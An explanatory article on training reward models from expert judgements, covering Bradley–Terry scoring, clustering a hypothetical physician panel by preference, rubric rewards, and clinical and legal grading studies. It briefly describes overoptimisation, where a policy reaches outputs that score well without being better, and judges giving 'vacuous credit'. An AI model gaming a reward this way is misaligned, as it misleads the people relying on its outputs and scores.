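# Learning Expert Preferences for AI Outputs with Reward Models and Clustering

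## Reward models, expert panels and the case for grouping feedback

A reward model takes a prompt and an AI output and returns a single number as a score. Developers train it to give higher scores to outputs that people prefer. Those people are usually paid annotators with written instructions, but developers turn to specialists for work that takes professional knowledge to judge, such as an answer to a patient or a draft contract. Specialists are scarce and expensive, and they disagree, often for reasons other than carelessness. Developers who train on their judgements have to decide whether one reward model can represent all of them, or whether to group the experts by preference and learn a separate reward for each group.

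Researchers train a reward model to score outputs because the policy, the AI model that produces them, generates far more during training than anyone could read. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The policy then went through 256,000 training episodes, each a single answer to a single prompt, and the reward model scored every answer. A physician who spent five minutes on each answer would need more than ten years of full-time work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and used human feedback on less than 1% of its system's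 interactions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes other advantages of separating the reward model from the policy. Developers can test the reward model on its own, and the policy can keep learning from outputs that nobody has labelled.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A comparison is one expert's choice between two outputs for the same prompt. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out. But a choice is not a score, and to get from one to the other developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, A) is the reward for output A to prompt x, then

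$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's, the expert is predicted to prefer A 75% of the time, and if it is 3 higher, 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players is used to estimate each player's chance of winning.

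Training consists of adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one comparison, with y_w the output the expert chose and y_l the one the expert rejected, the loss to minimise is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose again that the gap is 1.1 in A's favour. If the expert chooses A, the loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29. If the expert chooses B, it is −log 0.25, or 1.39. A larger gap would lower the first loss and raise the second by much more. At a gap of 3, they are 0.05 and 3.05. When experts choose A in three comparisons out of four, the average loss is 0.56 at a gap of 1.1 and 0.80 at a gap of 3, and the fitted gap is 1.1. The size of a learned gap therefore reflects how often experts chose one output over the other.

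The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward does not change them, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The layers below turn each prompt and output into a long list of numerical features. Liu and colleagues show that if those features stay fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, fitting the model reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features.

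### What developers do with the reward

The simplest use needs no further training of the policy. It produces several outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score ("best-of-N"). Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. In the usual pipeline developers first train a language model on human-written example answers, then fit a reward model to comparisons, and then adjust the policy to raise

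$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is an approximation, and a policy that drifts far enough can reach outputs that score well without being any better by the experts' own judgement, a failure that goes by the name of overoptimisation. Developers also use the scores for grading. Ouyang and colleagues chose between versions of their starting model by reward score. A newer family of methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but Liu and colleagues note that it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

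The mathematics is much older than its application to reward models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Kaufmann and colleagues date reinforcement learning from preferences to 2011, when two research groups introduced it independently. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and picked the better one. Between half an hour and five hours of comparisons was enough for most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues, brought the method to a wide public of language-model users. Some 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per ranking. They preferred the answers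 of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

### Learned rewards beside automatic checks

Much reinforcement learning in 2026 uses no reward model. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a piece of code has tests, a short program can compute the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, recommends making the task checkable wherever possible, because such a program returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute, and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But according to the guide, open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

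DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 shows the limit of rule-based rewards. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the version trained on such rewards alone wrote poorly and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek kept the rules for the first stage and added supervised and preference-based training at the end to repair the language. Developers now often use both kinds of reward together. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developers' report on the model of that name, describes task-specific checkers for tasks with verifiable answers and, for the rest, a reward model that is trained on preference pairs and compares each response with a fixed reference response. Other methods fall between the two. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards from rubrics, written lists of criteria against which a language model grades each output. *Reasoning over mathematical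 objects* (2026) replaces the single-number scorer with a language model, trained on synthetic judgements, that reasons about the output before judging it. Liu and colleagues regard checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, and the sources from 2026 support that view.

A program cannot check most expert judgements. It might confirm that the dose in a medical answer is right, but not whether the patient should have received one recommendation or a list of options. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) suggests that developers cannot rely on a general-purpose reward model for these judgements either. It describes a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on scientists' own preferences and tested on pairs it had not seen. In biology, this model predicted the scientist's choice 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best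 general reward model tested scored 49%, 53% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The specialised model was still wrong on about a third of the pairs, although the paper reports that it exceeded the level of agreement among humans.

### Eight physicians

In a hypothetical example, eight physicians form a panel, the group of experts whose judgements are used in training. They compare answers to patients' questions. A man of 58 with slightly raised blood pressure asks whether he should start taking tablets. One answer tells him in three sentences to start and to come back in a month. The other presents tablets and six months of diet and exercise as alternatives, and gives the likely benefit of each and the uncertainty of the estimates. Both answers are medically sound. Six physicians prefer the short answer because a patient can act on it, while two prefer the longer one because a patient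 cannot weigh options he has never heard of. The physicians split into the same two groups on other questions, for the same reasons.

A pooled reward model is fitted to everyone's judgements with no record of who gave which. Three quarters of this panel's choices go to short answers, so the pooled model learns a reward gap of about 1.1 in their favour. It would learn the same gap from eight physicians who each mildly preferred short answers and chose them three times in four. The formula includes the prompt and the output but not the person, which is why Liu and colleagues describe it as assuming that all annotators share one preference mechanism.

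The obvious alternative is a reward model for each physician, but labels are scarce. If each of the eight physicians supplies 100 comparisons, a pooled model can learn from 800 and an individual model from only 100. Splitting the physicians into groups of six and two would give the groups' models 600 and 200. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) makes the same case for clustering, as a compromise between personal reward models, which are impractical, and a single model, which fits nobody especially well.

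Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the case in more detail in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. Their method first learns features of robot movements from everyone's recordings, without labels. It then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels and refitting each group's reward model to its members. Finally, it trains one policy per group. Pooling labels within a group compensates for how few each user provides and reduces the effect of noise, and a handful of policies is easier to validate than one for every user. Easier validation matters where regulators are involved (the paper's example is powered exoskeletons for medical use, which count as medical devices in the United States), and it would also matter for medical advice. However, they tested the method in simulated locomotion environments, without specialists.

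Such an algorithm returns clusters, which are groups it has found in the feedback. The developer wants to find preference types. A preference type is a stable way of judging outputs that several experts share and that does not result from error, noise or a different reading of the task. A cluster may or may not match a preference type.

### The argument in four premises

The case for clustering expert feedback can be written as an argument with four premises.

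1. Specialists differ systematically in what they prefer, without being mistaken.
2. A pooled reward model hides the difference.
3. The labels available from a panel are enough to recover the groups.
4. Rewards learned per group hold for experts beyond the panel, and training on them improves the outputs.

If all four are true, a developer with a divided panel should group the experts and learn a reward for each group. If only the first two are true, the developer knows the pooled reward is misleading but has no alternative to it.

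The first premise requires that specialists' disagreements reflect real differences in judgement. If the two physicians who like full answers had thought they were writing for a colleague, clearer instructions would remove the disagreement, and a separate reward would preserve a misunderstanding. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* that experts varied widely in how difficult it was to align a language model with their evaluations, and that their stated criteria did not fully capture how they judged. This supports the idea of real differences in judgement. They also found that experts' judgements shift over time, which complicates any approach that relies on stable differences.

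The usual argument for the claim about pooling is that the larger group supplies most of the comparisons, so a model fitted to the mixture tends to learn that group's preferences. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness in personalised reward models, goes further and treats any model trained on mixed data as the majority's model. Its remedy is to train the model further on the minority's data, which requires knowing who belongs to the minority. *PAFO* has those group labels during training, but the developer with eight physicians does not.

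The third premise is therefore about the number of labels needed. The groups have to be inferred from the physicians' choices, and a comparison on which all eight agree because one answer is wrong doesn't help distinguish the six from the two. One way to need fewer labels is to learn as much as possible from all the raters together. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) fits a set of common features to all the raters' data and then freezes them, so only the weights on those features have to be learned for a new person. According to the paper, a few examples are enough to learn these weights.

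The last premise contains two claims, and a method could satisfy only one of them. The first is that a reward model can predict the choices of experts it wasn't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for contractors whose choices were used in training. The drop is small, but these contractors were hired for one project and screened with the same test, and each reward model pooled everyone it was trained on. It is harder to say whether a reward learned from two physicians would predict the choices of a third who shares their outlook. The second claim is that training a policy on the group's reward produces answers the group prefers. Prediction accuracy can't establish this, because a reward model can predict choices between existing answers and still lead a policy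 to write worse ones. The two physicians would have to compare new answers from a policy trained on their group's reward with answers from one trained on the pooled reward, without knowing which was which, and prefer those from their group's policy.

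## Training a reward model on expert judgements

A developer has to turn the eight physicians' judgements into a working reward model before asking whether the physicians fall into groups. A panel this small supplies only hundreds of judgements, so developers start from a language model that already contains a good deal of knowledge about the subject and use the judgements to adjust how it scores outputs.

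### The procedure, step by step

The developer first chooses prompts and gathers outputs for the experts to judge. The outputs have to vary in quality, because a model that has seen only good answers learns little about bad ones. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixing outputs from weak and strong models and adding human-written answers where relevant. The developer also has to choose which outputs to pair for comparison. If one answer is plainly wrong, every expert rejects it and the model learns little, but if the two are nearly identical, the choice is close to random. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test set for legal reward models, includes a pair only if the better answer scored at least 10% above the worse one and ranked in the top half of the answers.

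The experts then judge the outputs. Buckley and colleagues advise having two or more physicians score each output so that the developer can measure how often the physicians agree.

The developer continues training a general model on some of these judgements (fine-tuning) and keeps the rest for testing. All answers about the same patient have to go in the same set. Otherwise, the model could do well on the test by remembering a patient's diagnosis from training.

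Finally, the developer measures how often the model's scores match the experts' scores on the held-out cases, and compares that rate with how often the experts match each other. A model that matches physicians 80% of the time is doing badly if physicians match each other 95% of the time, but it has little room to improve if they match each other 78% of the time.

Raw agreement can mislead when most scores are alike. Suppose physicians give eight answers a 5 and two answers a 2. A model that gives everything a 5 agrees with them 80% of the time without telling good answers from bad. Kappa corrects for this. The version for ordered scores, quadratic-weighted kappa, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

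$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here O_ij is the share of outputs that the model scored i and the expert scored j. E_ij is the share we would expect if the two had scored independently, each with the same distribution of scores as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The model that always answers 5 also has a kappa of 0.

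### What each form of judgement tells the model

Experts can do more than choose between two outputs. The other common options are a numerical score, a rubric and a written critique.

| Form | What the expert does | What the model can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two outputs | Which of the two is better | The expert reads two outputs for one choice, and both may be bad |
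| Numerical score | Places one output on a scale | How good the output is, also relative to other prompts | Experts differ in strictness |
| Rubric | Writes criteria for a prompt, often with points | Which properties count, and how much | Slow to write, and limited to what the expert can put into words |
| Written critique | Explains what is right or wrong | Reasons, including ones nobody foresaw | Slow, and someone must still turn the text into a reward |

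A reward model learns only that a physician prefers the short answer from a comparison of the two answers about blood pressure. Scores of 8 and 7 would also show that both are good. A rubric could show that a clear next step matters more than a statement of uncertainty. A critique might include a point that no rubric covers, such as that this patient would stop reading after the third sentence.

A comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information. A score from 0 to 19 can carry up to 4.3 bits, and a rubric with twelve yes-or-no criteria can carry up to twelve. Real judgements carry less because criteria overlap and experts are inconsistent. Scores also depend on how strict each expert is. One expert's 8 may be another's 6, and a model trained on both experts' scores can fit this difference in strictness as if it were a difference between the outputs. In a comparison,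 the same expert judges both outputs, so strictness cancels out.

Most of the cost of collecting expert judgements is the experts' time. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a 2026 CNN report by Gold, puts the pay for such work at up to hundreds of dollars an hour. At an assumed $200 an hour and five minutes per answer, having two physicians each score the same 100 answers would cost about $3,300. Rubrics take more work at the start, but a language model can then apply them to any number of outputs, which is probably why they have become common in reinforcement learning on professional tasks.

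### Professionals as rubric writers

Gold reports that Mercor, one of the companies that recruit professionals for AI developers, works with tens of thousands of experts and pays them more than $1 million a day in total. The experts consult others in their field, write a rubric and grade a model's responses against it. The developer then trains the model to get good grades. One of the experts, the emergency physician Alice Chiao, draws on cases from her own practice and intervenes when a response is misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

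Rubrics don't remove differences of opinion. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics that would make a model funnier, and found that people disagree about what is funny. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the company needed experts who understood how humour varies from place to place. In effect, he wanted several rewards instead of one, with people grouped by geography rather than by their judgements.

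The best-known physician-written rubrics are in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 different criteria in total. The criteria cover communication and awareness of context as well as clinical accuracy. For a subset of 3,671 conversations, HealthBench uses 34 predefined criteria for critical behaviour, such as referring a patient to emergency care. Several physicians validated these criteria. Most of HealthBench's conversations are synthetic, whereas its successor, *HealthBench Professional*, uses conversations that physicians wrote while working with ChatGPT for Clinicians. At least three physicians wrote and adjudicated each of the successor's rubrics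 over three phases. Adjudication gives a cleaner test, but the final rubric no longer shows which physicians would have weighted a criterion differently.

Language models can write rubrics far more cheaply than people can, but so far the results are worse. In *RubricBench* (2026), a model judged less accurately with rubrics it had written itself than with rubrics written by people, and giving it more computation at test time did not close the gap. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B chose the better response on a general benchmark 57.0% of the time without a rubric and 50.6% of the time with one it had written. In Huang and colleagues' legal tests, writing a rubric first lowered Kimi K2.5's score by almost nine percentage points and changed four other models' scores by less than 1.5 points in either direction. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models fall back on generic criteria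 such as clarity and completeness, and miss the legal issue that decides the case.

### Rubrics as training rewards

To train a policy on a rubric, developers have to reduce it to one number. The usual way is to add up the points for the criteria that the output meets. With w_j for the weight of criterion j, and c_j equal to 1 if a language model acting as judge decides that the output meets it and 0 if not, the reward is

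$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies this to medicine and science. Expert-written rubrics were too scarce, so OpenAI models generated rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 items each. Each item has a label, such as "Essential" or "Pitfall", that determines its weight. The policy then trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several of the policy's answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

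Adding up a rubric's points discards information about which criteria an answer met. Suppose a rubric for the blood-pressure question gives 3 points for a clear next step, 2 for a follow-up date, 3 for presenting alternatives and 2 for stating the uncertainty. The short answer meets the first two criteria and the long answer meets the last two, so both score 5 out of 10. The total no longer shows the difference that the physicians disagree about, even though the scores on individual criteria record exactly that.

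Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to summing criteria because answers that meet very different criteria can receive the same reward. They borrow a method from educational testing that treats the criteria like exam questions measuring one underlying quality, and give more weight to criteria that separate the current answers well. Across four test sets, a policy trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hardest medical and scientific criteria. But the method assumes that meeting any criterion is a sign of higher quality. That assumption can fail when experts disagree, as when two of the eight physicians value a full list of options and the other six find it a nuisance.

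The judge is another weakness. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a judge awards points for information that the answer does not contain. In its tests, judges sometimes still gave credit after the required information was deleted. Such errors are harmful in GRPO because it reinforces answers that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. If three answers score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, training reinforces the third. But if 0.2 of that answer's score was for a warning it doesn't contain, its true score is 0.4, which is below the corrected average of 0.43, and training should have discouraged it. *MetaRubric* adds explicit checks that the required information is present and adapts the rubrics during training. On medical tasks, it consistently did better than training with fixed rubrics.

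*Autorubric* (2026) gives a small example of how much policies gain from criteria that experts have written or edited. It used 402 instruction-following prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each, and the judge cost about $12 for the whole run. The average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but this gain is inflated because *Autorubric* also used these validation prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints. The score on the training prompts began to fall after the third pass through the data. Because the experiment measured only rubric scores, it does not show whether the experts who curated the criteria would have preferred the new answers.

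ClinAlign, cited in *ConRub-Med* (2026), tries to get more out of clinicians' work by taking the rubrics they have refined and distilling them into general principles for reuse on new questions. *ConRub-Med* has several language models write criteria independently and looks for agreement among them. This makes the rubric less dependent on any one model, but agreement between models is not evidence that physicians would agree.

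### PrecepTron: learning a panel's scores from a few cases

Rubrics still leave room for interpretation, and some experts can apply the same rubric more strictly than others. Buckley and colleagues trained a model, PrecepTron, to apply a rubric as particular physicians do. They collected 9,217 scores from seven studies, in which 11 physicians had graded answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The experiments cover five tasks, including diagnosing published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and scoring diagnostic reasoning against a 19-point rubric.

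The researchers first tested existing models as graders, using the published rubric and no training. On the 19-point rubric, physicians gave the answers 74% of the available points on average. For the same answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave 74%, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. None of the eight models agreed with physicians as closely as physicians agreed with each other on all five tasks.

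PrecepTron starts from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Buckley and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

B and A are thin matrices that share an inner dimension r, called the rank. Buckley and colleagues set r to 16 and the scaling factor α to 32. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, this means learning 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. They suggest that the method, together with only three passes over the data, limits how much the model can change and so protects it from overfitting. They trained a separate correction for each rubric on 20% of the cases, or on two cases if a task had fewer than ten. This gave 2 to 46 training cases per task.

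The table gives agreement with the physicians' scores on held-out cases, with kappa in brackets. On the two diagnosis tasks, agreement means a difference of at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5. On the other tasks, it means a difference of at most 10% of the scale.

| Task | Before training | PrecepTron | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
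| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Management decisions | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Diagnosis, emergency department | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

The rise from 46% to 61% came from training on 93 scored responses to two cases. This is encouraging for a panel with little time, but the test was also small, with 185 responses to the four remaining cases. The confidence intervals were computed by resampling responses, not cases, so they do not show how much the result would change with four other patients. Training also did not improve every measure. Kappa fell in the emergency department even as agreement rose, and PrecepTron stayed 15 points below the physicians on management decisions.

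The comparison with physicians also slightly favors PrecepTron, because phys
icians' agreement is measured between individual scorers, while PrecepTron's is measured against the score the physicians settled on or, if they didn't settle on one, their average. If two physicians give a consultation note 6 and 8 out of 10, they disagree, but a model that gives it 6, 7 or 8 agrees with their average of 7. A model can therefore have a higher agreement figure than physicians without judging better than a physician.

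Most scores in such data are high, and a model can lower its training loss by giving nearly everything a high score. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues grouped the training examples by whether their scores fell in the bottom, middle or top third of the scale, then repeated examples from the smaller groups, up to five times, to match the size of the largest. Without this balanced resampling, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, while agreement fell only from 79% to 77%. These figures are averages over three training runs, so the released model's kappa of 0.80 on this task is probably partly due to luck. On the other four tasks, kappa was as high or slightly higher without resampling, although the paper presents it as a general safeguard.

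Prompting did not achieve the same result as fine-tuning. Giving Qwen3-32B five scored examples in the prompt helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. GEPA, which automatically searches for better prompts, lowered agreement on management decisions from 72% to 63%. The comparison with the five-example prompt isn't quite even, since the fine-tuned model saw far more examples, but GEPA could use the same training cases. Larger models sometimes did better without fine-tuning. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% on diagnostic reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 84% on management decisions. PrecepTron's practical advantage is that it runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patient data elsewhere.

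PrecepTron learns to predict scores rather than comparisons and does not use the Bradley–Terry model. It could serve as a reward model because it can score any answer, but Buckley and colleagues used it only for grading and report no policy trained on it. When they gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens of each published case, roughly 40 words out of more than a thousand, its ten suggested diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases, by PrecepTron's scoring. They conclude that the rubrics may reward good guesses over clinical reasoning. A policy trained to raise these scores might therefore learn to guess well. It would also adopt the standards of the panel behind the scores, as PrecepTron does.

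### Answer keys and expert opinion

Developers who cannot afford many expert judgements often use reference answers instead. For Chinese law, Huang and colleagues took questions with authoritative answers, mostly from judicial examinations, and had two models write six responses to each. GPT-5.2 scored the responses against the reference answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a training pair. This produced about 39,000 pairs, none of which records a lawyer's preference.

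They trained two kinds of reward model on these pairs. A Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a verdict on the two responses, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict matches the recorded preference. The table shows how often each picked the better response on the 1,331 pairs in LegalRewardBench.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
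|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Prompting, with the reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Bradley–Terry, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that such training brings "limited and inconsistent gains" and recommend prompting a strong general model instead. The Qwen3-8B results support this conclusion. Bradley–Terry training made the model worse, and generative training on 39,000 pairs helped less than showing it the reference answer. But for the older Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry training added about seven points and helped more than showing it the reference answer. Claude Opus 4.7 was the strongest judge overall, scoring 86.9% from prompting alone and 91.8% with the reference answer.

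Reference answers helped most on tasks with a legally correct answer, such as predicting a sentence or the outcome of a case. On these tasks, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. On drafting legal documents, some models improved, but GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 became less accurate. The evidence on drafting is weak because there were only 124 pairs, but the pattern makes sense. A model can use a reference answer to check whether a response reaches the right conclusion and covers the required points. If both responses do, as with the two answers about blood pressure, the reference doesn't help the model choose between them, and the choice is a matter of professional opinion.

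LegalRewardBench provides little evidence about opinion, because Huang and colleagues filtered out disagreement when they built it. Legal annotators wrote the rubrics from the reference answers, and automatic scoring produced a provisional preference for one response in each pair. Human annotators then checked every pair, and only those where the annotator agreed with the automatic preference were kept. This filter removes errors, but it also removes any pair where a lawyer had good reason to prefer the other response. High accuracy on the benchmark still has some practical value. When ten reward models each picked the best of four responses to questions from two other legal benchmarks, their ranking was almost the same as on LegalRewardBench, and the best of them raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3.

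Doctors' opinions play a larger part in *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test for models that judge answers about medical images. Three general practitioners, each with four or five years of experience, compared two answers for each of 1,026 cases on six dimensions, including accuracy, comprehensiveness and creativity. Of the 32 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors most often, at 68.9%. Models built for medicine mostly scored around 55%, and guessing would give 50%. Huang and colleagues also found that a model specialised in law had no clear advantage as a judge, so training a model in a subject doesn't seem to be enough to make it a good judge of answers in that subject.

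It is hard to tell how far 68.9% falls short of what is possible. Ding and colleagues report, as evidence of consistency, that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer they checked, but this is always true when three people choose between two options. They add that all three agreed on most dimensions, but they do not compare the models' accuracy with the rate at which one doctor agrees with another. They also did not use the doctors' choices to train their own judges. They trained one judge on answers by a 72-billion-parameter model and another to prefer those answers to answers by a 2-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5% for the first and 54.9% for the second. The larger model's answers are no doubt better on average, but a judge trained to prefer them learns what separates a large model from a small one, which may have little to do with what doctors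 value.

### Making a few expert labels go further

When expert judgements are scarce, a developer can first train a reward model on plentiful general preferences and then adapt it to the experts' preferences. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. They trained LLaMA-7B on about 91,000 general comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then on comparisons from one of four domains, such as business or academic work. Average accuracy on the domain preferences was 83.1%, compared with 77.9% without the general training.

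Adapting a reward model can damage what it learned before. A model that has learned to prefer a researcher's style may become worse at recognising harmful answers. Cheng and colleagues found two remedies. Using more varied general data in the first stage preserved more of the general ability, at the price of about one point of domain accuracy. The other remedy was to have the model practise writing the preferred response while it learned to score, by adding a second term to the loss:

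$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{comparisons}} + \mu \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{writing}}$$

Setting μ to 0.1 preserved much more of the model's general ability and hardly changed domain accuracy (82.9%), but setting it to 1 noticeably reduced domain accuracy.

The experiment used ChatGPT in place of real professionals. ChatGPT responded as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host, and the response written in a domain's role automatically counted as the preferred one for that domain. The reward models had to recognise four deliberately distinct styles, which is probably easier than learning how two physicians' preferences differ, and they were trained on roughly 49,000 comparisons per domain. The order of training can be applied to real experts more safely than the numbers can.

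A developer can also use the expert judgements to decide which general data to learn from. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give each comparison in a large mixed dataset a weight w_i, so that the reward model minimises

$$\sum_i w_i \cdot \text{loss}_i$$

The method then searches for the comparison weights that give the trained model the lowest loss on a small target set. All weights start at 1. After a stretch of training, the method differentiates through the training steps to calculate how a slight change in each weight would have altered that loss. It raises the weights of comparisons where an increase would have reduced the loss, lowers the others and repeats the process. This gives more influence to comparisons that resemble the target set and less to spam and careless choices.

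Driss and colleagues tried this with 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people vote on model responses. Their target was a set of 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. With weighting, the loss on separate test comparisons fell from 0.663 to 0.557. Random guessing gives 0.693, so without weighting the reward model had learned very little about the target domain. The typical probability it gave to the recorded choice rose from about 52% to 57%, which is a clear improvement but still far from reliable.

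In a separate experiment with a smaller Arena sample, Driss and colleagues compared setting aside some target comparisons to learn the weights with adding them all to the training data. Using 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data gave a lower test loss for every amount of target data they tried, from about 1,700 comparisons to the full set. They could also learn the weights with a model of 0.5 billion parameters and reuse them for one of 7 billion, which reduces the compute needed.

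Eight physicians could supply 250 comparisons in an afternoon or two, but Driss and colleagues did not collect any such comparisons. Their "Expert" target set, on which weighting also helped, consists of ordinary Arena votes on specialised prompts. However many physicians take part, weighting can only amplify preferences that are already in the large dataset. If hardly any Arena users chose the answer that sets out the options and their uncertainties, no choice of weights will teach the reward model to value it as the two physicians do.

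## Why experts disagree, and what a single reward model does with it

Two of the eight physicians keep choosing the longer answer. They may have a different view of what patients need, but they could also make the same choices because they were careless, lacked some knowledge or got an unclear instruction. A developer has to rule out these other causes before training a reward model on the disagreement with the other six.

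### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | In the blood-pressure example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency in one expert | A physician picks the long answer on Monday and would pick the short one on Thursday | Ask again |
| Unequal competence | A physician rejects the short answer because she wrongly believes the tablet is unsafe with another medicine the man takes | Supply the missing fact |
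| Different readings of the task | A physician assumes that a nurse will go through the answer with the patient | Clarify the instruction |
| Different priorities | A physician thinks patients should choose their own treatment, even if some then do nothing | See what difference remains |

Only different priorities can form a preference type, and only if several experts share them.

A developer can measure how consistent physicians are by asking each of them the same question twice. Suppose a physician follows her general view in 90% of her choices and slips in the other 10%. Her two answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two physicians with the same view also agree 82% of the time, but two with opposite views agree only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If physicians match their own earlier choices 82% of the time and each other's much less often, inconsistency can't fully explain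 their disagreement. The timing of the second question matters because a physician may remember her first answer after an hour, and may have changed her mind after six months. Lin and colleagues found that experts' judgements shift over time.

Disagreements caused by missing facts are harder to separate from disagreements about priorities. Suppose the developer tells the panel that many patients who receive a list of options never start any treatment. A physician who then switches to the short answer had a different estimate of what patients do, while one who replies that the decision is still the patient's has a different priority. The developer should give all eight physicians the same information, because the majority may be the ones who lack it.

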